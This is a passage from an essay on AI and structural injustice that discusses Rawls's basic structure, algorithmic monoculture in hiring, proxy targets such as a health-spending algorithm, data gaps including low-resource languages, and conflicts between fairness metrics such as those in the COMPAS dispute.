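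The answer matters most for those who follow Rawls, because he applied his principles of distributive justice to what he called the basic structure of society. He defined this as the way the major social institutions "fit together into one system", assign fundamental rights and duties, and shape the division of the advantages of cooperation. It includes the constitution, the legal forms of property, the organisation of the economy and the family. Outside it, people may largely pursue their own aims. Rawls's theory requires an economic system to be arranged for the greatest benefit of its worst-off members, but it doesn't require this of a chess club. The boundaries of the basic structure have never been entirely settled. The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin, whom Himmelreich and Lim discuss, criticised Rawls for paying too little attention to families, where women do most of the unpaid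 work and so lose opportunities elsewhere.

In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Gabriel, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, argues that AI can be part of what Rawls calls the basic structure of society. He thinks that courts, banks and welfare offices consist of people and technology working together. When a court adopts a risk score for bail decisions, its practice changes, and so does who benefits and who is harmed. Gabriel takes from Rawls two grounds for applying principles of justice to a practice: it helps to maintain the background conditions for fair agreements, and it has a "profound and pervasive impact" on people's life chances. He thinks that AI in credit, insurance and welfare now meets both conditions. He is less sure about search engines and recommendation systems, which affect what people believe and want but may have little to do with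 background justice.

If Gabriel is right, organisations that deploy such systems have duties to the public that few companies would acknowledge. They must be able to justify the systems in terms that citizens with different values could accept, and a private goal such as profit is not enough. They must also ask whether another design would leave the worst-off people better off.

*What do we teach to engineering students* (2024) counts technology as part of the basic structure because it shapes markets, laws and the family. This reasoning would also include a drought, which shapes markets and families but is not an institution. Gabriel avoids the problem by concentrating on technology that institutions use to make decisions. However, his two grounds apply to whole practices, such as lending or sentencing, and do not determine when a particular model is part of the practice and when it is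 replaceable equipment, like a court's printers.

Combining Archer's ideas with Rawls's gives a workable criterion. An AI system is part of the social structure for people in a given position if they cannot avoid it by dealing with somebody else. They then face it much as they face a law or a custom. It is part of the *basic* structure if it also affects something as important as work, housing, income or liberty. Both conditions can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

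For the person who receives the email, a spam filter is a tool they can adjust or replace. For a small firm that sends newsletters, the large email providers' filters are part of the structure in which it does business, and it has to write its messages accordingly. But usually only some sales are at stake, so the filters are hardly part of the basic structure.

A single employer's screening tool affects something important, who gets a job, but rejected applicants can try other employers. The tool is therefore used within the social structure but isn't part of it, unless the employer is the only large one in town. It may still be unfair. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) objects that Rawls's focus on principles for a whole society leaves problems about fairness in local contexts unresolved. The fairness of a single employer's tool is one such problem.

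A model that most employers use meets both conditions. An applicant who fails its test has almost nowhere else to apply, and no single employer could improve her prospects much by dropping it. This can happen without anybody planning it if each employer buys the product that works best. Real cases, such as the hiring software at issue in the lawsuit against Workday, may fall in between.

### The arithmetic of a shared model

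Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that make the same errors. Suppose a hundred people apply to ten employers, and each employer rejects 80% of them. If the employers decide independently, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 0.11, so about eleven people get no interview. If all ten employers use one model with one cut-off, eighty people get no interview.

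The proportion who fail everywhere changes gradually between these extremes. If *k* of the ten employers share a model and the others decide independently, the decisions of those *k* employers count as one, so the proportion is 0.8 to the power of 11 − *k*.

| Employers sharing one model | Applicants whom all ten reject |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 8 | 51% |
| 10 | 80% |

Every row has two hundred interviews, because each employer interviews twenty people. If the employers decide independently, about eighty-nine people share those interviews, whereas if they all use one model, twenty people get ten each. If each employer then hires one person, ninety applicants end up without a job either way. The shared model makes the same people bear the shortage of jobs every time, though it doesn't cause the shortage, just as Sandy's low score doesn't cause the shortage of flats. When the employers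 advertise again next month, the eighty people the model rejected will be rejected again unless their applications or the model has changed.

Eleven per cent is too optimistic a figure for hiring without AI, because human recruiters read the same CVs, want similar things and share many prejudices. Some people also deserve rejection everywhere. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of would-be lawyers who have not passed the bar exam. Still, human employers differ. The paper cites an audit by Kline and others in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant who met a biased firm might therefore be treated more fairly by the next one.

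In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision is usually not morally troubling by itself, but becomes so when it leads to this kind of exclusion. An employer who throws away every CV in an ugly font is foolish, but the applicants can go elsewhere. If every employer used software that rejected those CVs, some people would be shut out of their careers because of a font. Creel and Hellman extend the point to different algorithms built from the same data.

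### Whether employers lose as well

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that even employers can be worse off when they share a more accurate algorithm. In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. Each firm can use its own recruiter or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same list.

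The proof assumes that when two equally accurate lists disagree about the best candidate, the candidate ranked first on either list is still better on average than the one ranked second on it. It also assumes that the firm that chooses second does better when its rival used a less accurate list. Under these assumptions, however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will want to use whatever the other does, although both firms would be better off if neither used it.

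Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. A recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. (Both rankings follow the Mallows model, one of those that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a list less likely by a constant factor.) If both firms rely on their own recruiters, the average hire is worth 1.241. If only one firm switches to the algorithm, its average rises to 1.277 and its rival's falls to 1.229. The rival then does better by switching too, which leaves both firms at 1.236, lower than when they both used recruiters. When the firms share a list, the one that chooses second has to take the runner-up, and it loses the chance that a separate ranking would have identified someone better.

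The loss in this example is only about half a per cent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much welfare a hiring market can lose when employers act on shared advice or pursue their own interests. It likewise concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. This is reassuring for employers, but the same applicants can keep losing out even when total welfare holds up.

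### What researchers have measured

Early experiments gave mixed results. Bommasani and colleagues trained models on American census records to predict outcomes such as employment and health insurance. In one condition, all the models learned from the same people's records, and in the other, each learned from different people's records. Models with the same training data generally failed the same individuals more often, even when overall error rates were nearly identical. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that only compared groups would miss much of it.

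Bommasani and colleagues also tested foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. In one test, models predicted whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Models trained from scratch failed on the same pictures most often, though the researchers had expected this of models built on a shared foundation. They suggest that the foundation model's much broader training stopped the models built on it from picking up the quirks of one small dataset.

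Language models have since made the question more pressing, because employers can now buy apparently different models from many companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions. They looked only at cases where two models were both wrong. This matters because two good models will often agree simply by being right. Among the 71 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. Among the 349, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern holds, models have probably grown more alike as they have improved.

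Kim and colleagues had twenty language models rate sixty CVs against thirty job descriptions, and simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If twenty employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used a variety of models, about 20% got none, compared with the 75% who would get none if every employer used the same model for the same job.

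Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, looked for the stage of training at which models come to agree. They tested ten models from ten developers, including Google, IBM and Alibaba, both before post-training (the base model) and after it. Each prompt contained a job vacancy and two applicants, and the model had to choose which applicant to interview. The researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation date to signal race, gender and age. They ran every version twenty times, swapping the order of the applicants halfway, for a total of 121,600 decisions per model.

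An applicant counted as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant less than half the time. Ten independent coin tosses would exclude an applicant about 1% of the time. The actual rate was 5.6% for the base models and 17.3% for the post-trained ones.

Much of that increase may be harmless. Post-trained models paid more attention to how well an applicant's skills, degree and past jobs matched the vacancy, and most of their extra agreement was unrelated to demographic traits. If one of two applicants is clearly better, perfect recruiters will all reject the other. The differences by age are harder to defend. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of the older applicants and 14.5% of the younger ones, although their profiles were otherwise the same. In the one model family whose intermediate versions Bone and colleagues could inspect, the age bias grew during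 training on examples of good answers, which was also the stage that most improved the choice of applicants.

The experiment used short artificial profiles and models small enough to run on a single chip, so the exact rates may not carry over to real hiring. But it suggests that an employer who switches suppliers may get much the same decisions. A supplier whose model dominates the market can change that model, which would make the resulting exclusion avoidable in McKeown's sense, but when ten companies' models converge, no single company can undo the convergence.

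### The case for sharing, and for lotteries

A shared model also has advantages. In another simulation by Kim and colleagues, sixty applicants competed for thirty jobs, and employers adjusted their offers until the places were full. When all the employers used one model, the people who found work got jobs they liked better on average, because the favoured applicants received many offers and could choose. This average excludes the thirty people who found no work. The shared model also reduced the disadvantage of applicants who could send few applications, as might somebody like Sandy, who has little time to apply for jobs. When employers ranked people at random, applying to thirty of them instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find work. With a single shared model, it made her only about twice as likely.

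Employers did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model. They did best with several companies' newest models, which were more accurate than the rest but also more alike. Accuracy mattered more than variety here, so deliberately using less accurate models just to increase variety looks like a bad idea.

A shared model should also be easier to correct than biased recruiters, whom an investigator has to find firm by firm, because one repair reaches every employer who uses the model. But somebody has to look for the fault first. New York City requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, yet Kim and colleagues note that researchers have rarely studied how far several firms' decisions coincide. Bone and colleagues want regulators to measure this overlap, because no single firm can see it.

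Another proposal is to leave some decisions partly to chance. Jain, Creel and Wilson defended this in their 2024 paper *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely on Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. Suppose the ten employers that share one model each interview the top-scoring 10% of applicants and fill their other interviews by separate lotteries among the next 40%. Each person in that middle group has a one-in-four chance of an interview with each employer, and only about a 6% chance of getting none. The proportion of all applicants who get no interview falls from 80% to about 52%, with the same number of interviews.

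The lottery's downside depends on how informative the scores are about people in the middle group. If the difference between the fifteenth and the forty-fifth applicant is mostly noise, the employers lose very little. If it is real, they will pass over some better applicants, who may feel unfairly treated. The lottery also doesn't help applicants in the bottom half. If the model has wrongly put older applicants there, somebody still has to correct the model.

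## How unjust conditions enter training data and prediction targets

Correcting a model requires finding the source of its fault. Sometimes the source is a false record, as when a screening company confuses a tenant with someone of the same name. But a model can also learn an unjust pattern when every record is accurate, because people choose what to build, whom to record, what to measure and what to predict before training begins.

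### From funding to labels

Himmelreich and Lim look for the influence of social structure at each step of AI development, starting with funding. AI research is expensive, so powerful companies and institutions usually decide which problems researchers work on. For example, landlords can pay for a model that predicts which tenants will fall behind on rent. Similar methods might predict which landlords will neglect repairs, but the tenants who would want that model, like Sandy, can't afford to commission it.

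The next step is deciding whom to record. People enter credit files by borrowing and medical files by seeing a doctor, so someone who has paid rent in cash for twenty years may have no record of paying reliably. Himmelreich and Lim also point out that crime data reflect police practices as well as the amount of crime. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 drug offences a year, but police patrol the second twice as heavily, so they record 10 offences in the first and 20 in the second. Every entry is true, but a model that learns from them will rate the second neighbourhood as having twice as many drug offences.

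Unjust conditions can also enter data through the choice of what to measure. Madaio, Mayfield and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond "Fairness"*, note that American standardised tests once included questions about polo, regattas and ballet. The answer sheets correctly recorded who knew what a regatta was, but that knowledge depended a good deal on family wealth. Test makers responded by comparing the results of different groups. Madaio and colleagues object that the field has neglected more basic questions, such as how to define "ability" and whether anyone should be predicting it.

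Developers then have to choose a target variable, the quantity that the model learns to predict. They must turn a loose idea such as creditworthiness or academic potential into a column of data, and they often settle for a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Himmelreich and Lim stress that these choices contain views about society. For example, giving a gender field only two options treats gender as binary.

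Finally, people supply the labels, the "right answers" from which a model learns. A hiring model may learn from supervisors' ratings of past employees. Each rating accurately records what the supervisor thought, including any prejudice. For language models, the labels include choices between two answers, made by raters who are often poorly paid and usually follow a developer's guidelines. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, note that formal written Hindi is typically the kind treated as "correct". A model that learns from raters with that standard will avoid the mixture of Hindi and English that millions of people speak.

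### Spending as a proxy for need

The choice of prediction target can do harm even if the model's predictions are accurate. Suppose a hospital runs a programme that gives very ill patients extra help from nurses. Because medical spending is easier to measure than need, the hospital selects patients with a model that predicts their spending for the next year. Two patients each have 10 units of need. The health system spends $1,000 per unit on the first and $700 per unit on the second, perhaps because she lives a long way from the nearest clinic. The model correctly predicts spending of $10,000 and $7,000. The programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of $8,000 or more, so it admits the first patient but not the second.

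A more accurate model would not help the second patient, because this model makes no errors. Lowering the cut-off to $7,000 would admit her, but it would also admit people in the first patient's position who have only 7 units of need. Wherever the hospital sets the cut-off, people in the second patient's position have to be about 43% sicker than people in the first patient's position to reach it. If the hospital predicted need itself and admitted everyone with 8 units or more, both patients would get in.

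*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a very similar case in American health care, involving a widely used commercial algorithm that selected patients for programmes of this kind. The researchers could see the system's inputs, target and results together, which outsiders rarely can. They studied insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict total medical spending for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

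Black and White patients with the same algorithm score had almost the same health spending. At the median score, care later cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients, and they also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney failure.

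Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. In a comment on the study for *Nature*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) wrote that "treatment that is inaccessible is, by definition, cheaper". The overall averages hid this gap because Black patients in the sample were much sicker. They cost $8,442 a year on average, against $7,540 for White patients, so the health system didn't appear to be spending too little on them.

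Himmelreich and Lim use this gap to show how structural explanations work. Stereotypes may make doctors less responsive to Black patients, even if the doctors have no conscious prejudice. In many parts of the United States, Black patients live further from clinics and hospitals. Black Americans also trust the medical system less. People often trace this distrust to the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, but Himmelreich and Lim cite evidence that too few Black Americans know about the study for it to explain the distrust directly. Distrust seems to affect care. In a trial that Obermeyer and colleagues cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the preventive care on offer than those assigned to a White doctor.

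### What 17.7% and 46.5% mean

The study's best-known figures describe the patients at or above the 97th percentile, whom the hospital identified automatically. Black patients made up 17.7% of this group, but 46.5% in a simulation that removed the racial gap in health at the cut-off.

The paper's abstract calls this an increase in "the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help", which sounds like a percentage of all Black patients. Himmelreich and Lim report it that way, writing that more than 46% of Black patients should have received help and only 17.7% did. The true proportions were far smaller. If 3% of the sample scored above the cut-off, the hospital automatically identified between 4% and 5% of its Black patients, and would have identified about 12% under the simulation.

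A hospital would also find it hard to match the simulation's result. The simulation repeatedly replaced a White patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Only Black patients could move up, although there may have been sicker White patients below the cut-off too. The researchers also trained three models of their own in the same way, changing only the target, and these are a better guide to what a hospital could achieve. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

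| Target variable | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients among those selected. That group included fewer of the expensive patients and more of the sick ones, who are presumably the people the programme is meant to help.

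The doctors who made the final decisions corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference may be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

### The repair and its aftermath

Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company kept the data and the training method but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

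When the paper appeared in October 2019, this was still an experiment. The researchers were working unpaid with the company on a better measure of health, which they hoped to include in a future version. Later guidance for health care, *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias*, adopted the standard that the algorithm had failed. It calls an algorithm unbiased if patients with the same score have the same basic needs. A later evidence review, *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, found 58 relevant studies. Of these, 41 dealt only with ways to reduce bias or disparities, and 14 only with the effects of algorithms on disparities. Researchers were apparently more interested in reducing bias or disparities than in measuring the harm that algorithms did.

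In McKeown's terms, the algorithm's part in the injustice became avoidable once the company knew about it and had a remedy that worked. That remedy, a new target variable, gets more Black patients into one programme but doesn't address causes of the spending gap such as distance from a clinic.

### Three faults with different remedies

An eviction file that names the wrong tenant contains a factual error. The remedy is to correct the error, so tenants need a way to see and dispute their files.

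The hospital's spending records were accurate, but the spending they recorded was unjust. Changing the second patient's $7,000 to $10,000 would make the file false and hide the evidence that she gets less care. Instead, the hospital should choose another prediction target or admission rule, and the health system should spend more on her.

Which of these faults a record has can depend on how it is used. Arrest records may be accurate about arrests but misleading about crime. They are good data for a police chief deciding how many cells to staff on Saturday night. A developer who uses them to predict where people commit offences is treating arrests as a measure of offending, and the errors in that measure depend on where police patrol.

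A model can also fail people because the data contain too few of them. Suppose one in five tenants falls behind on rent, both among people born in a city and among recent immigrants. If a company has records of 2,500 tenants from the first group, its estimate of their arrears rate will usually fall between about 18% and 22%. With records of only 25 immigrants, its estimate for them could easily fall anywhere from 4% to 36%. A landlord who relies on that estimate may turn away immigrants because of a few unlucky cases, or trust them too much.

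*The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024), a paper on discrimination law in the European Union, stresses that the right remedy depends on why a model performs worse for some people. A medical model may need a patient's sex as an input, because symptoms can differ between men and women. Developers can also oversample a small group, which means counting its records several times so that errors about its members weigh more in training. This can help the group without making predictions worse for anyone else. But counting 25 tenants' records a hundred times adds no new information, so often the only real remedy is to collect more data.

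However, more data would not have fixed the hospital's algorithm, because extra records of Black patients' spending would only have made its forecasts of their spending more accurate.

Even a large group can suffer if the data contain too little information about each person in it. Suppose 70% of one group would repay a loan and 40% of another, and a bank lends to anyone whose chance of repaying seems better than even. If the bank knows only the group averages, it lends to everyone in the first group, including the 30% who won't repay, and to no one in the second, including the 40% who would. *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty* (Reich, 2021) shows that uncertainty often disadvantages groups with lower average outcomes in this way, even when the model ignores group membership. The bank could respond with affirmative action, lowering its threshold for the second group. Reich contrasts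 this with "affirmative information", in which the bank learns more about people in that group, perhaps from their rent payments, so that it can recognise those who will repay.

### Predictive justice

Philosophers disagree about whether poor predictions for a disadvantaged group are unjust in themselves. In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone (2023) argue that they can be, however they are used. On their principle, a model is unjust if someone could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without disproportionately worsening it for advantaged ones.

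Suppose a model that detects skin disease from photographs is right 95% of the time on light skin and 80% of the time on dark skin. If its developers could reach 90% on dark skin by giving up one percentage point on light skin, the model is unjust. But if gaining one point on dark skin would mean losing ten points on light skin, the model does not violate the principle.

The principle sensibly doesn't require equal performance. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even the best possible model for every group will generally perform better for some groups than for others, because their circumstances differ. A gap therefore shows little until we know whether developers could have narrowed it. Lazar and Stone likewise treat a gap as less serious if it has an innocent statistical cause, and more serious if it comes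 from past injustice or if a powerful organisation such as a state endorses the model.

One argument starts from the claim that tools for describing the world tend to work better for people who are better off. Software that watches students during online exams, for example, works worse for darker skin, partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the norm. Such tools are partly a product of injustice and help to sustain it. Developers therefore have reason to prioritize the people whom earlier tools served badly.

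Lazar and Stone apply their principle to predictions rather than decisions, and they give reasons to keep the two apart. If a judge cites a prediction to justify a decision, but an engineer has already adjusted that prediction to produce the decision the engineer prefers, the justification is circular. The engineer has also made a political choice that belongs to someone with the authority to make it.

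The main objection is that predictions by themselves wrong nobody. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) argues that a model as such cannot be the source of unfairness. On this view, COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, discriminates only when judges act on it. A parallel dispute concerns human beliefs. If another guest at a party takes you for a waiter because of your race and asks you for a drink, the belief seems to wrong you even more than the request does. *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing* accepts that it seems so but denies that beliefs in themselves can wrong anyone.

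This objection seems right about a model that nobody uses. If the skin-disease model is never used, it is hard to say whom its errors have wronged. But developers often release models without knowing who will use them or for what, and by the time a clinic relies on one, it may be too late to collect better photographs. Even if the injustice occurs only when somebody acts on the predictions, developers can foresee that somebody will, so Lazar and Stone's principle is plausible as a duty of developers.

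The hospital algorithm shows a more serious limitation of the principle. The algorithm predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients, so if performance means success at predicting the chosen target, it largely satisfies the principle. The principle is useful when records are too thin, but it can't replace a judgment about what to predict.

### Languages with little text

Thin records are a particular problem for language models, which need enormous amounts of text. Khanna and Li scored 7,613 living languages on vitality and online presence. The vitality score combines the number of native speakers with how securely the language passes from one generation to the next. The online score measures the language's presence in sources that include 159 billion web pages and 64 million Wikipedia articles. About 2,000 languages, or 27%, scored high on vitality and low on online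 presence. Only 33% scored high on both. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but very little text on the platforms that matter most for training, while Icelandic, with about 320,000 speakers, has a disproportionately large amount.

Khanna and Li describe the 2,000 languages as having millions of speakers, which can't be true of each one. If each had two million native speakers, together they would account for about half of humanity, before counting native speakers of Mandarin, Spanish or English. The cut-offs are also unclear, because Khanna and Li call them medians but 60% of the languages score above the vitality cut-off. The web data date from November 2023 and measure the supply of text, not how well any model handles a language. A model can carry over some of what it learns from one language to another.

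It is safer to conclude that many languages in healthy daily use provide little training material. This fits the pattern of a structural injustice quite well, because it can happen without anyone at an AI company disliking a language such as Javanese. European institutions spent decades building digital resources for even small languages, while many languages of formerly colonised regions received no such investment. Khanna and Li also describe a vicious circle in which poor service from AI discourages people from using their language online, leaving even less text for training later models.

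How much this harms people depends on their other options. Many Javanese speakers also write Indonesian and can use a model in that language. The people harmed most are probably those who speak only a language with little text, and who may already have had the least schooling. Collecting more web pages won't help them if no more exist in their language. Khanna and Li recommend investing first in keyboards, spell-checkers and, where necessary, a standard spelling. They also recommend letting speakers control how companies use their data.

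### Whether an accurate model only reports the world

A developer would be partly right to reply that an accurate model only describes the world, and that people who dislike the description should change the world instead. Reformers need accurate records of unjust facts. Obermeyer and colleagues could demonstrate the spending gap only because the hospital had kept good records of both illness and cost. Their findings also give no reason to object to a finance department using the same forecasts to plan its budget.

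A model predicts only the target that somebody chose. If it predicts that a patient will cost $7,000, the conclusion that this patient needs less help is an interpretation, and the admission rule depends on that interpretation. The hospital could have obtained an equally valid prediction of the same patients' chronic conditions.

The developer's reply is stronger when the prediction target is what actually matters. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) cites some estimates that violent crime is on average five times as common in Black neighbourhoods of the United States as in White ones. It compares two systems that would both send more police to Black neighbourhoods. One forecasts crime from historical data. The other uses cameras, spread evenly across the city, to respond to crimes that people have just reported. Loi and colleagues think the forecasts are less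 fair, and that Lazar and Stone's principle can't explain why, since both systems operate in the same unjust society.

Loi and colleagues' own explanation is a test of whether the evidence would still be informative if the injustice had never happened. Camera footage would still show who committed a crime. They argue that past crime in a neighbourhood would predict future crime much less well if segregation and lack of investment had not concentrated crime there. Some forecasts pass the test, because pickpockets would work in busy stations even in a just society. When evidence fails the test, they recommend more caution about using it to punish or restrain people.

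The test explains why an accurate forecast can still be a troubling reason to stop and search somebody, but it is difficult to apply because nobody can observe the city as it would have been without segregation. Himmelreich and Lim warn that it is hard to tell which differences between people would remain in a just society. The test also seems to miss the hospital's mistake, because spending would still be evidence of need in a just health system, and better evidence than it is now.

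How people use a forecast also matters. Loi and colleagues point out that a city could respond to predicted crime by changing the physical surroundings that make crime easy. If it installed street lights instead of adding patrols where it expected assaults, an innocent resident walking home would be safer and no more likely to be searched.

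## Why a model that passes fairness tests can still deepen injustice

Developers can test before deployment whether a model works equally well for different groups. They use fairness metrics, which are statistical conditions on a model's outputs across groups, such as equal error rates. These tests catch faults, but they tend to conflict with each other when the groups differ in the outcome the model predicts. They also don't show why the groups differ or what happens to people after the decision.

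### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as White people to have a high-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, Black people were about half as likely as White people to have a low-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same proportion of Black and White defendants with high scores reoffended.

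*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings were correct, and that no imperfect score could have satisfied both sides, which used different metrics. A score is *calibrated* if people with the same score reoffend equally often, regardless of group. Northpointe used a related condition, predictive parity, which applies only to people who score above a cut-off and are labelled high-risk. It requires the same precision in each group, meaning that the same proportion of these labels are correct. ProPublica compared error rates instead. The false positive rate is the proportion of people who don't reoffend that were labelled high-risk, and the false negative rate is the proportion of people who do reoffend that were labelled low-risk.

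The conflict comes from the groups' base rates, the proportions of their members who reoffend. Suppose a court uses a model to score 1,000 people from each of two groups. In both groups, the model labels 60% of the people who will reoffend as high-risk, and 60% of its high-risk labels are correct.

| | Group with a 50% base rate | Group with a 30% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
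| High-risk labels among them | 300 | 180 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| High-risk labels among them | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

In general, if *p* is the base rate, *v* the precision and *t* the proportion of true cases that the model catches,

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*.

If a model's positive predictive value and true positive rate are the same in both groups but the base rates differ, the false positive rates must also differ. In the data Chouldechova analysed, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants.

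A developer could equalise the error rates instead, for example by accepting a false positive rate of 40% in both groups. The second group would then have 280 false high-risk labels and 180 correct ones, so only 39% of its high-risk labels would be correct, compared with 60% in the first group. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the same label differently depending on the defendant's group.

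The conflict is less absolute than it sounds. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a weaker condition than calibration that is compatible with equal error rates. The philosopher Brian Hedden has argued that fairness does not require satisfying most fairness metrics, using an example about people who hold coins. In a simple version, two rooms contain twenty people each. In the first room, ten people have coins that land heads 90% of the time and ten have coins that land heads 10% of the time. In the second room, the figures are 60% and 40%. Someone who knows all this predicts heads for everyone whose coin favours heads. On average, ten people in each room will toss tails. The prediction is wrong for one of those ten in the first room and for four in the second, because people in the second room are harder to predict, even though nobody has been treated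 unfairly.

In a reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, other researchers accept Hedden's conclusion for some systems but argue that the metrics may still be necessary for some of the most widely used systems. The coin example shows that a gap in error rates is not enough to prove unfairness. But it leaves out how people came to hold their coins, which matters a great deal in court.

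### Where different base rates come from

Part of the gap in the COMPAS data may come from measurement, since the data record rearrests, which depend partly on where officers patrol. Another part may be real, if more Black defendants return to neighbourhoods with few jobs and little support. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (Zhang and Hosoi, 2024) adopts Ben Green's view that the conflict between metrics largely reflects inequality in the world outside the model. The conflict in the table would disappear if the base rates were equal, but while they differ, the choice of metric determines who bears which errors.

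Comparisons between racial groups can also hide the conditions that need changing. Tang, London and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* that researchers should measure conditions that people share because of where they live or which institutions they use. They point out that a government can improve the school funding or air quality in a postcode, but not the postcode itself. Among African American women in California, the median annual income was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. Comparing these women as a single group with everybody else would miss this difference.

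Tang and colleagues also examined breast cancer screening in an American health system that had one guideline for all its regions. On average, White women in the poorest areas were first screened over three years later than those in the richest. No model made these decisions, but the case shows that care can be unequal even under a uniform rule. Poor transport may explain the delay, though the researchers don't claim to have established the cause.

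A remedy aimed only at racial groups can miss the same conditions. In Tang and colleagues' mathematical model of college admissions, applicants' preparation depends on whether they come from a rich or a poor region, and minority applicants are concentrated in the poor one. If a college reserves places for minority applicants, non-minority applicants from the poor region compete with better-prepared applicants from the rich region for fewer open places, and a larger quota makes this competition harder. The result depends on the assumption that race makes no further difference to preparation within a region. A remedy based only on region would miss discrimination by teachers within a school.

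### A fair loan for Mandy

Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, argues that fairness metrics are too narrow, using a case that recalls Young's Sandy. Mandy applies for a loan from a company whose algorithm allocates loans fairly, but the same company has helped to price her out of housing. A technology firm might do this by bringing thousands of well-paid employees to a city with few empty flats. If the price of a modest flat rises by $60,000 and Mandy gets a $20,000 loan on the same terms as everybody else, she is further from having a home, even though the algorithm made no error.

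The argument has four steps:

1. Fairness metrics rest on ideals of distributive justice. They measure how an algorithm shares out a benefit or burden, such as loans or time in jail.
2. Structural injustice also includes the power relations and social processes that put people in their positions before anyone shares anything out.
3. A metric calculated from an algorithm's outputs leaves these relations and processes out.
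4. So an algorithm can satisfy the metric while it, or the company that owns it, contributes to a structural injustice.

Kasirzadeh concludes that algorithmic fairness "does not accommodate structural injustices in its current scope". She still wants to keep questions of distribution, because she regards distributive and structural justice as complements.

### What a metric is for

In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) agree with Kasirzadeh that passing a statistical test does not prove a system just, but they think metrics can detect a kind of structural injustice. A theory of distributive justice describes who ought to get what. Real systems make mistakes, so some people get less than they ought to, and these mistakes may mostly affect one group. Suppose justice requires a bank to lend to everyone who would repay. If the bank wrongly refuses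 10% of these people in one group and 30% in another, comparing error rates will reveal the pattern.

This meaning of "structural injustice" is narrower than Young's. Mandy's lender could make equally few mistakes in every group, and the housing market could still exclude her. Hertweck and colleagues accept this limit, since they consider only what can be evaluated with a decision-making system's own data.

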